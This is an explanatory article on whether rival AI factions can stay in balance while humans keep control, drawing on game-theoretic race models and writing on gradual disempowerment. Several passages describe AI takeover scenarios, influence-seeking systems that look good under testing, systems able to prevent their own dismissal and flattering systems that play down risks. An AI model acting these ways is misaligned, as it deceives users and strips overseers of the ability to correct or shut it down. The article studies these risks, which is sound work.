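# Can rival AI powers stay in balance while humans keep control?

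## Competing factions, human control and what a stable arrangement would need

In a balance of power in artificial intelligence (AI), several companies or states have advanced AI systems and none can impose its will on the rest. Researchers in AI governance, economics and political science have asked whether such a balance could last, and whether people would keep control of their AI systems and institutions while it did. These are separate problems, because rivals can stay at peace while each stops answering to its own population, and governments that answer to their voters can still go to war.

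### Factions and polarity

A faction is a company, state or other group that decides how to train a set of advanced AI systems and what to tell them to do. The main examples are the companies that build the strongest models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the governments of the United States and China. The boundaries between factions are blurry, since a company trains its models under the laws of a state that may one day want to direct those models itself. A country may also contain more than one faction. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that an American superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would in practice be controlled by very few people, perhaps those in one company or one part of the national security establishment.

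AI systems might also become players in their own right. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, worried that training could produce systems that seek influence for themselves, because such systems would have a strong reason to perform well in training. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, mention the possibility of AI systems that effectively own themselves. The word "faction" is best kept for groups that humans lead. An AI system that nobody directs is an additional player, and its presence usually means that some faction has lost control of it.

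The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the vocabulary of polarity into this debate with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's notes on the book's eleventh chapter, describes a multipolar scenario as one "where no single agent takes over the world". Scholars of international relations use the word more narrowly. They distinguish between one, two, and more than two centres of power (EA Forum entry on polarity, 2021), so they would call a world with two great powers bipolar. In the AI literature, a world with two or more rivals is multipolar if no single faction or AI system can impose its will on all the others, and unipolar if one can. A multipolar world usually becomes unipolar when one faction gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everybody else.

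Bostrom (2005) had earlier named the unipolar case a "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?*, defining it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine would all qualify. A singleton can stop arms races, which independent powers may be unable to do, but if it goes bad, there is nobody outside to correct it. By contrast, when one state among many ruins itself, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to somewhere better.

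Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broad enough to include some balances of power. He allowed that a self-enforcing moral code could be a singleton if enough agents followed it and it was strict enough to coordinate their behaviour worldwide. A very strongly enforced treaty among AI powers would come close to that. He also thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. If he was right, a multipolar world would be temporary, and judging its stability would mean asking how long it would last and what would replace it.

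### Two levels of control

"Human control" can mean at least two things. Leaders' control means a faction's human leaders can direct, correct or stop their own AI systems. Public control means people outside the leadership can influence what the faction does, for example by voting, working, buying or suing. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it.

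A government could draw most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits while its AI systems still carried out its leaders' orders. The leaders would remain in control, but the treasury would no longer depend on citizens' wages. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. A general strike would barely hurt it, so the citizens would have lost their leverage, which is the ability to withhold something another party needs or to harm that party. Katzke and Futerman describe a more violent version, in which the few people who control a superintelligence have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as foreign ones, which makes a coup much easier.

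In the other case, leaders and the public both lose control. Christiano imagines armies and bureaucracies so automated that their heads have only nominal authority. A military leader issues an order and the systems ignore it. The leader's attempts to respond may also fail, because they depend on the same systems. Voters could replace the leader, but the successor would inherit those systems. This is why the public tends to lose control when leaders do, although leaders can keep control when the public loses it.

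Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Their framework does not require humans to control AI systems directly. A population could in principle stay secure and well fed under systems that nobody fully commands, provided it could still choose its goals and see them met. That condition is demanding because people who cannot correct a system are relying on its alignment (the degree to which it pursues what they want) to last indefinitely.

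### Equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. People who hope for a lasting balance look for an equilibrium because no one has to enforce it.

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, studied it in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In an AI version, factions A and B each choose whether to hold back or race ahead. The payoffs below come from *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004), a philosopher's study of cooperation. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher is better.

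| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help unless something makes it binding, because each side would gain by breaking it.

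The trust game, also called the stag hunt or assurance game, looks similar but works differently. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. With Skyrms's numbers for the hunt and the same two choices for the factions, the game looks like this.

| Trust game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
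| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here, if B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back too and only 3 by racing, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a faction that holds back alone gets nothing. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so A should hold back only if it is more than 75% confident that B will. A faction that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the probability at one half, should race.

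Restraint is harder to sustain with more players. If a faction has four rivals who choose independently, and a single racer spoils the arrangement, each rival must be about 93% likely to hold back for there to be a 75% chance that all four do. David Hume described this difficulty in the eighteenth century, writing that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share but a thousand cannot. Laboratory experiments reported by Skyrms are a little more encouraging. Most people chose the cooperative option in the first round, and over repeated rounds whole groups settled on cooperating or playing safe, largely according to how many had cooperated at the start.

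Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. Suppose that after every round there is a 60% chance of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Each player either always races, or holds back until the other races and then races for good. If both start by holding back, each earns 2 a round, or 5 in total. A player who always races against a partner who starts by holding back earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 4.5 in total. Neither player then gains by switching to constant racing. Two constant racers also have no reason to change, so both outcomes are stable, as in a trust game. With these payoffs, restraint stops being an equilibrium if the chance of another round falls below one half. This matters for AI because a faction that expects to win a decisive advantage also expects the game to end, which gives it less reason to hold back.

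Which game describes the rivalry between AI powers therefore depends partly on the technology and on what leaders believe about it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust game, because even the winner risks war, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But a government that thinks it can win safely would rather race while others hold back than join them in restraint, which would put it back in a prisoner's dilemma.

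A government that fears losing control of superintelligence may still race to build it. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, building is the safer choice. They would wait only if they put the chance of China building one below 10%. Their ambitions could stay the same, but they would need more confidence that China would hold back.

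A faction may also face a trust game with its own AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models such a game between human authorities and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what humans can. The humans choose whether to trust the AGI or strike first, and the AGI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Peace can be an equilibrium if the AGI expects to lose by fighting, but conflict is the only equilibrium if it expects to gain or break even.

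### The double requirement

A stable arrangement is not necessarily a good one. In the prisoner's dilemma, both factions dislike the outcome, but neither can do better by changing its choice alone. The trust game has both a good and a bad equilibrium, and Skyrms notes that a large population that makes occasional random mistakes will spend almost all of its time in the bad one.

The tables also leave out the public. The payoffs belong to the factions, or more exactly to whoever decides for them, so two governments could reach the cell marked 4, 4 and keep every treaty they had signed while ruling over populations with no say in anything. An arrangement worth wanting would have to ensure that no faction gains by attacking, racing ahead or cheating, and that no faction gains by removing humans from its decisions.

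Peace between factions and human control of AI can fail independently. Peace fails if a faction with a temporary lead cannot credibly promise to spare its rivals later (a commitment problem), however carefully humans supervise its machines. Human control can fail even in a peaceful world through delegation, as people hand decisions and tasks to AI systems. Suppose a company that lets AI decide works faster and more cheaply than one that keeps people in charge. The first table then applies with "keep people in charge" replacing "hold back" and "let AI decide" replacing "race", so each company automates, even if all of their directors would rather not. Kulveit and colleagues expect roughly this, with those who resist the pressure to automate losing out to those who do not.

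People also cannot count on rivalry among AI systems to protect them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds that competition among AI systems can raise humans' share while the systems still need something from humans. Once that dependence ends, human cooperation has no value to the systems, no matter how many there are.

### How the question developed

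Bostrom's 2014 chapter was mostly about economics. He expected that in a multipolar world with cheap machine workers, light regulation and secure property, wages would fall to the cost of the machines, perhaps below what a person needs to live, while owners of capital took the income. In 2019, Christiano described how humans could lose control without any single AI seizing power. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Critch blamed competition itself, telling a story in which automated companies trade among themselves until even their boards cannot tell whom they serve. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from companies to states and culture. They used the term "gradual disempowerment" for humans losing influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

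David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, who all worked on that paper, then organised a workshop on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria" in July 2025, according to Schaeffer's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025). The announcement for this first workshop included the question "which positive equilibria are stable, if any." Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell countered that with only two states there is an equilibrium in which citizens' welfare survives.

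After the first workshop, Duvenaud wrote in his *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI, and that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". A second workshop, on post-AGI economics, culture and governance, followed in San Diego that December. The organisers planned a third for May 2026 in Berkeley, with Christiano and Critch among the speakers, and were still asking whether any equilibrium preserves human values that do not help in competition.

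## The argument that competition erodes human control, and the replies

The argument that competition erodes human control began as a set of stories about how it might happen. Christiano's *What failure looks like* starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. That method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is a powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expected it to advance easily measured goals much faster than other goals.

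Most institutions already pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Companies pursue profit and police forces pursue low crime figures, and these targets roughly match good products and safe streets as long as nobody optimises for them too hard. Christiano thought that under much stronger optimisation, profit would come mainly from manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and crime figures would fall because the police suppressed complaints. People would notice and adjust the targets, which would work for a while. Eventually the adjustments would become too complicated for people to design, so they would hand that job to machine learning too, and it would again be optimised for something measurable. A state could refuse to go along, but Christiano expected it to fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

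Christiano's second story is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. They are hard to remove because any test for good behaviour also rewards systems that have learned to look good. If the systems can outthink human inspectors, the inspectors must also be AI systems, which may have the same fault. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, when failures would spread from one automated system to another and people could no longer recover.

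Christiano meant both stories to describe what happens if researchers fail at alignment, so they leave open whether rivalry would be dangerous if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

### The production web

Critch's argument centres on competition itself. In the main story of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, including settling disputes among staff. Companies that decline to use it fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities then start to trade mainly with one another, because they close deals faster than anyone else. One of them adapts the software to do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years these companies have replaced almost all their workers, who leave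 with generous severance pay. Critch called the resulting network a "production web", a group of companies that can keep running without input from outside.

Nobody has an obvious reason to object. The web sells goods very cheaply, and antitrust law in the story judges companies by whether consumers benefit, so there is no case to bring. The companies move to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. By the time people are sure the web is working against them, it supplies their basic needs and can defend its facilities. It then uses up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

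Critch retold the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom until stricter countries give way. Critch calls this pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to keep one member away. Reforming or closing a single company would likewise do little to a production web. Critch thought people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

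He applied the same idea to war. In his example, two countries each build AI to monitor the other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation against any attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. A human in the loop would not prevent this if that person's orders are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. Keeping a person in the chain of command is therefore a weak form of human control when that person has no independent information and no time to get any.

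A faster version of the production web illustrates how rival powers could stay at peace while humans lose control. Three networks of automated companies begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid fighting, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own. The networks keep to this agreement while humans die out.

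These stories don't show that people would lose control of AI that served them faithfully. In the production web, Critch described the companies' real objectives as opaque networks of parameters, shaped in the early days by whatever made businesses productive. Such companies are already misaligned with their shareholders, who presumably want to stay alive. The story therefore shows how competition could lead people to deploy badly aligned AI and keep it running.

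### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues tried to make the argument general enough to survive good alignment of individual systems. They make six claims.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human preferences fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
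3. If the systems come to need people less, both of those influences weaken and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system aggravates trouble in the others, as when a company turns its wealth into political influence.
6. If several systems drift at once, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

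The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Voting, striking and boycotting are explicit control, because people use them on purpose. Kulveit and colleagues call the other kind of influence implicit alignment. Shoppers in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and the shoppers have money mostly because they do useful work too. This happens without anyone having to vote for it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and that labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the only kind of economy anyone has seen is one that serves people as a by-product.

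States depend on people in a similar way. A government needs taxpayers, and it needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders. Automated police and armies would remove that check and could make protest easier to predict and suppress. Less obviously, AI could also change which beliefs survive. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a creed that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can also create and pass on ideas, a creed hostile to humans could keep spreading without human believers. The paper's early, mild example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model.

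The state can regulate companies and voters can discipline the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these checks and balances may not protect people, because harmful influence can spread through the same channels. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both law and public attitudes. A remedy in one place can also create a weakness in another. If AI takes most jobs, a government can tax the profits and pay everyone an income. That would solve the economic problem but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Asking the state to protect people from manipulative AI media would give it more power over what they read. Giving voters more power over the state would make policy more vulnerable to whatever was manipulating voters.

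The outcome could be mild or severe. In "relative disempowerment", people remain rich, perhaps richer than now, but their share of influence shrinks. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to obtain necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Many people would accept relative disempowerment if it went no further, but they would have few ways to stop it from getting worse.

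The argument establishes that an important safeguard would disappear, but gives weaker support for the claim that nothing would replace it. Institutions that no longer needed people might still serve them because their owners or leaders told the AI systems to do so.

### Whether owners of obedient AI would coordinate

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that even if people stop earning wages, income would flow to the human owners of capital, because AI systems do not own property by default. If AI systems did earn wages, cheap copying might push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax whatever was left. Competition gives owners a reason to let AI manage their money without supervision, but not to give the money away.

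The same reasoning applies to political leaders. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the states that matter most. If alignment works, each of them could have a truthful superintelligent adviser who would warn them if current policy was heading for disaster. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which can make restraint an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma. The critic could not see how, concretely, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI laboratories would end up powerless. The critic argued that, at worst, they could sit in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then collect the proceeds. The critic guessed that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper also found its argument about concentrated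 power more robust than its argument that everyone would lose out.

The critic who makes this objection still agrees that states would lose their incentive to look after citizens, and that a small group of owners and officials could end up with most of the power without anyone staging a coup. The public would lose control even though leaders kept it. Most of the world's population might hardly notice the difference between this future and the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. The difference matters for prevention, however, because a small group that still commands its machines could choose to share power.

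Owning capital may also protect people less than the critic supposes. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shareholders also need courts to uphold their claims. The comparison is imperfect because the people who displaced the aristocrats were other humans, and the aristocrats did not have advisers much more intelligent than they were.

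A better reply is that an AI system can obey its principals and still be misaligned. Suppose a board reviews its AI chief executive's plans every week, then finds that rivals who review theirs once a quarter are winning all the contracts. The board tells the AI to check in less often, and the AI complies. The boards are in the same prisoner's dilemma as companies deciding whether to automate. If the AI makes a thousand decisions between reviews, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being one the board would endorse, there is only a 37% chance that the board would endorse all of them. Many people would call this AI misaligned, since a faithful agent would avoid anything its principals would find disastrous, and they would conclude that better alignment fixes the problem. The opposing view is that alignment is always a matter of degree, and that competition determines how much of it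 companies are willing to pay for.

The same notes contain a more pessimistic scenario that the critic found more convincing than expected. It describes a world with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of smaller firms adapting models for particular markets. The AI systems do not seek power, but they flatter their users and play down long-term risks. People who rely on them get ahead and adopt beliefs that justify what they do, for example that an AI system has a right to spend resources on its own projects. Honest AI remains on sale, but fewer and fewer people want it, and those who do start fewer companies and own a shrinking share of the economy.

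The two accounts differ in how many people have to agree and in whether those people want the truth. With nineteen rivals instead of four, each would have to be about 98.5% likely to hold back for restraint to be the better choice in the trust game. A handful of leaders with honest advisers could plausibly reach an agreement, but hundreds of companies whose customers prefer flattery would probably need governments to impose one. The structure of the AI industry therefore matters for human control, apart from its effect on the risk of war.

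### Whether people could still change course

Gradual change gives people time to learn. The critic argued that much of the work on this problem could wait, because people will understand it better once it begins, will have AI to help them, and will have very strong incentives to act if everyone is losing out. The story also depends on AI systems staying partially misaligned, which may not happen. Companies would have millions of fast AI researchers working on alignment over the same years. Reasonably well-aligned systems would improve their successors. Badly aligned ones might sabotage the work, but the danger would then be an ordinary AI takeover.

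Christiano was less confident that people could wait. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees. He said people could not simply dismiss the AIs, because there would be no other way to get the work done and because the AIs would be able to prevent it. The first reason would hold even if the AIs were perfectly obedient. A country that reversed course while its rivals did not would also face the military and economic disadvantages that Christiano described in 2019.

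Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject an earlier step in the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies because organisations had to change before they could make good use of them. They expect people to remain in control and a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising AI. If they are right, workers would keep some leverage and legislatures would have time to respond. Their argument is more persuasive about the pace of change than about where it ends, because companies can automate supervision too. In Critch's first story, the managers' jobs are automated first.

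A further reply is that handing decisions to AI may be good for people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that refusing to hand over control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice is not worse off for delegating the decision. But the patient can change doctors, and can usually tell after a while whether the treatment is working. People can delegate to AI and still keep control if they can similarly replace the AI and tell whether its decisions are working, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode both abilities.

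### The strategy-stealing assumption

Even if humans cannot compete as workers, their values might still do well. *Can Goodness Compete?*, a July 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, separates labour from the values that direct it. Parents who are bad at fighting can still keep their children safe by hiring a security guard. Carlsmith thinks it is clear that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive in almost every job. The important long-run question is whether AI systems working for human values can compete with AI systems working for something else.

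Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption implies that rival AI powers can stay in balance while humans keep control. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then copy that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. Applied to AI, the assumption is that whatever a group with bad values can do to gain power, a group with good values and similar resources can do too. Carlsmith's example is a competition between a utilitarian and an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both build factories, gather energy and defend themselves in the same way, and they differ only in how they finally use what they gain. If the assumption is right, each faction should roughly keep its initial share of influence. The main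 concerns would then be how influence is divided at the start and whether AI can faithfully represent people.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition could still be ruinous. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, so an agreement that each can trust would help both. He considers this the easier problem, at least in principle, because nobody wants the waste. The harder problem arises when good values are a handicap, so that strategy-stealing fails. He illustrates it with "locusts", agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maker would never do that, since it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. It would gladly agree to a slower race, but a locust would have no interest in such an agreement because fast expansion is its only goal.

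Less exotic handicaps may matter more. A faction that refuses to lie or steal has fewer options. The most effective strategy might involve oppression or suffering that a decent faction would reject. A faction that cares about biological humans has to protect fragile bodies, which gives its enemies something to threaten. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. A faction that never stops to check for mistakes also saves time. Liberal democracies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith warns that this is a small sample for judging every possible political system.

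The size of the handicap matters a great deal. Suppose two factions start at the same size, and their growth rates are proportional to the share of output they reinvest. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 5% of its output on human welfare and reinvests the rest. By the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,300-fold, so it is still 63% as large as its rival. If it had spent half its output on welfare, it would be only 1% as large. Keeping people safe and comfortable would probably take a small and falling share of a rapidly growing economy, so a faction that does this seems unlikely to fall far behind in peaceful competition.

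War could change that result. A faction 63% as large as its rival can survive if defence is easier than attack, but may not if a modest advantage is enough for conquest. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose around 20% of the future's expected value, and thought serious precautions would be necessary if space warfare did not favour defence enough. Nobody has good evidence on whether space warfare favours defence, and Carlsmith was surprised at how confidently people tell him that it does.

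According to Carlsmith, the classic answer to this problem is to prevent or limit the relevant competition. This is hard to do, because agreements among willing parties do not bind a locust. Some authority must be strong enough to stop a locust from arising or to contain it afterwards, and an authority that powerful comes close to being a singleton.

### One faction or many

The best argument for having many factions is Bostrom's point that nobody outside a singleton can correct it. In a world with several superintelligences, later builders can learn from the first one's errors. Dividing power also keeps any one group from locking in its values permanently, which protects against both cruel leaders and well-meaning ones who are wrong about ethics. And if companies and states can survive coming second, they have less reason to cut corners on safety to come first.

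Critch thought that runaway networks of self-building factories ("locusts") were more likely to appear in a multipolar world, because competition selects for whoever produces fastest. Bostrom saw a singleton's ability to stop arms races as an advantage, and that ability would extend to stopping locusts. Aligning each faction's AI at the start may not be enough if selection later favours systems that spend nothing on people, whereas a singleton could decide to spend the 5% on them.

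The two sides disagree about whether well-aligned AI systems could contain a bad one. Suppose there are four factions and each has an independent 80% chance of aligning its AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.8%, and the chance that all four succeed is 41%. If well-aligned systems can contain a bad one, as police forces contain most criminals, the first figure is closer to the relevant one, and having many factions is much safer than having one. If a single bad system can do irreparable damage, the second figure matters, and a lone faction with its 80% chance is safer. The chances would not really be independent, because AI companies use similar methods and could all make the same mistake, which weakens the case for having many factions.

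There could also be a few rival factions, rather than one or thousands. A few factions can negotiate and watch each other for cheating, and if one goes wrong, others can still object. With thousands of independent AI powers, agreements become hard to reach and outcomes depend more on selection than on anyone's decisions. Coordination is therefore a reason to prefer a few factions to many, but having only a few does little to secure public control inside each one.

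## Models of the race between factions

Economists and philosophers have used simple mathematical models to work out how much safety rivals would sacrifice to finish first, and whether having fewer rivals would help. Most have a single prize, which is the advantage over everyone else that goes to whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI. The models differ mainly in how bad a disaster would be compared with losing, and in whether one careful competitor can make a disaster less likely.

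### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly instead of causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, they don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

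The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Giving up all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, which makes little difference if µ is 10 and capabilities range from 0 to 10. If µ is close to 0, the teams are about equally capable and the least careful one wins, so the only equilibrium is for every team to abandon precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three levels of knowledge. When µ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

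| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely, and so, surprisingly, does more knowledge of capabilities. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can only consider average outcomes. If it lowers its safety *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. The added danger counts against it only when it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of µ/(*en*). With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and µ = 2, that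 level is 1, so both teams take full precautions.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader has to worry about the runner-up. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and *e* is 1, so the runner-up sees no value in a rival's success. The runner-up can overtake by setting its safety just over 0.3 below the leader's, and it will do so as long as that leaves it any chance of succeeding. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

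There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, the race can also be safer if every team knows every team's capability than if each knows only its own.

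Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, sharing technology and, in some circumstances, keeping capabilities secret, though they noted that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Their model leaves out the risk that ignorance of a rival's capabilities could lead to war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states might each expect to win a war against the other. Secrecy might therefore make a technology race safer while making war more likely.

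### When pausing is in a state's interest

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues dropped that restriction to find out when two states would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Their model has four variables. The first is the capability gap, which is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. The second is the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*. The third is the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, *C*, which falls on both states whichever built it and can be greater than 1, the value of a safe win. The fourth is uncertainty about what it takes to build a superintelligence, or whether anyone can. The greater this uncertainty, the less a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's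 chance of winning.

In this model, each state either pauses, which sets its safety at 1, or races, which sets it at 0.85. A state that pauses can still win, but it takes longer and does no harm if it wins. A racer that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Their median forecast of human extinction is often about 5%, but 38% to 51% of researchers in a large survey put the chance of a comparable disaster at 10% or more.

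Depending on the variables, the two states end up in one of four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds.

- In *harmony*, both pause, because a catastrophe would be so costly that racing isn't worth the risk.
- In *preemption*, both race, because each fears its rival's victory too much to hold back. This is most likely when they are neck and neck.
- In *trust*, the two states are in a trust game, with mutual pausing and mutual racing both stable.
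- In *subversion*, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because the frontrunner's caution gives it a chance to overtake.

### A worked example

In this example, whose figures are not from the paper, two equal states are in a winner-take-all race. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 80% of the time. When a racer wins, catastrophe follows 15% of the time. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. State A's average payoffs are as follows, and B's are the mirror image.

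| A's payoff | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12*C* |
| **A races** | 0.68 − 0.12*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If both pause, each wins safely half the time. If A races alone, it wins safely 0.8 × 0.85 = 68% of the time and causes a catastrophe 0.8 × 0.15 = 12% of the time. If A pauses while B races, A wins safely 20% of the time and B causes a catastrophe 12% of the time. If both race, A wins safely 0.5 × 0.85 = 42.5% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 15% whoever wins.

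If B pauses, A does better by racing when 0.68 − 0.12*C* > 0.5, or *C* < 0.18 ÷ 0.12 = 1.5. If B races, A does better by racing too when 0.425 − 0.15*C* > 0.2 − 0.12*C*, or *C* < 0.225 ÷ 0.03 = 7.5. So only mutual racing is stable when *C* is below 1.5, only mutual pausing is stable when it is above 7.5, and both are stable in between. *C* must be much higher for a state to pause against a racing rival because pausing alone reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%.

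In the middle range, when *C* is 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 73% confident that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 15% when *C* is 5. A state that thinks its rival is 50% likely to pause should race if *C* is below 2.7 and pause if it is above.

The results are very sensitive to the assumed chance of catastrophe. If racing carried a 5% chance of catastrophe and gave the same boost in speed, the two thresholds would rise from 1.5 and 7.5 to 6.5 and 27.5. Two governments could therefore agree about how terrible a catastrophe would be and still choose differently, because one trusts its engineers more to prevent it.

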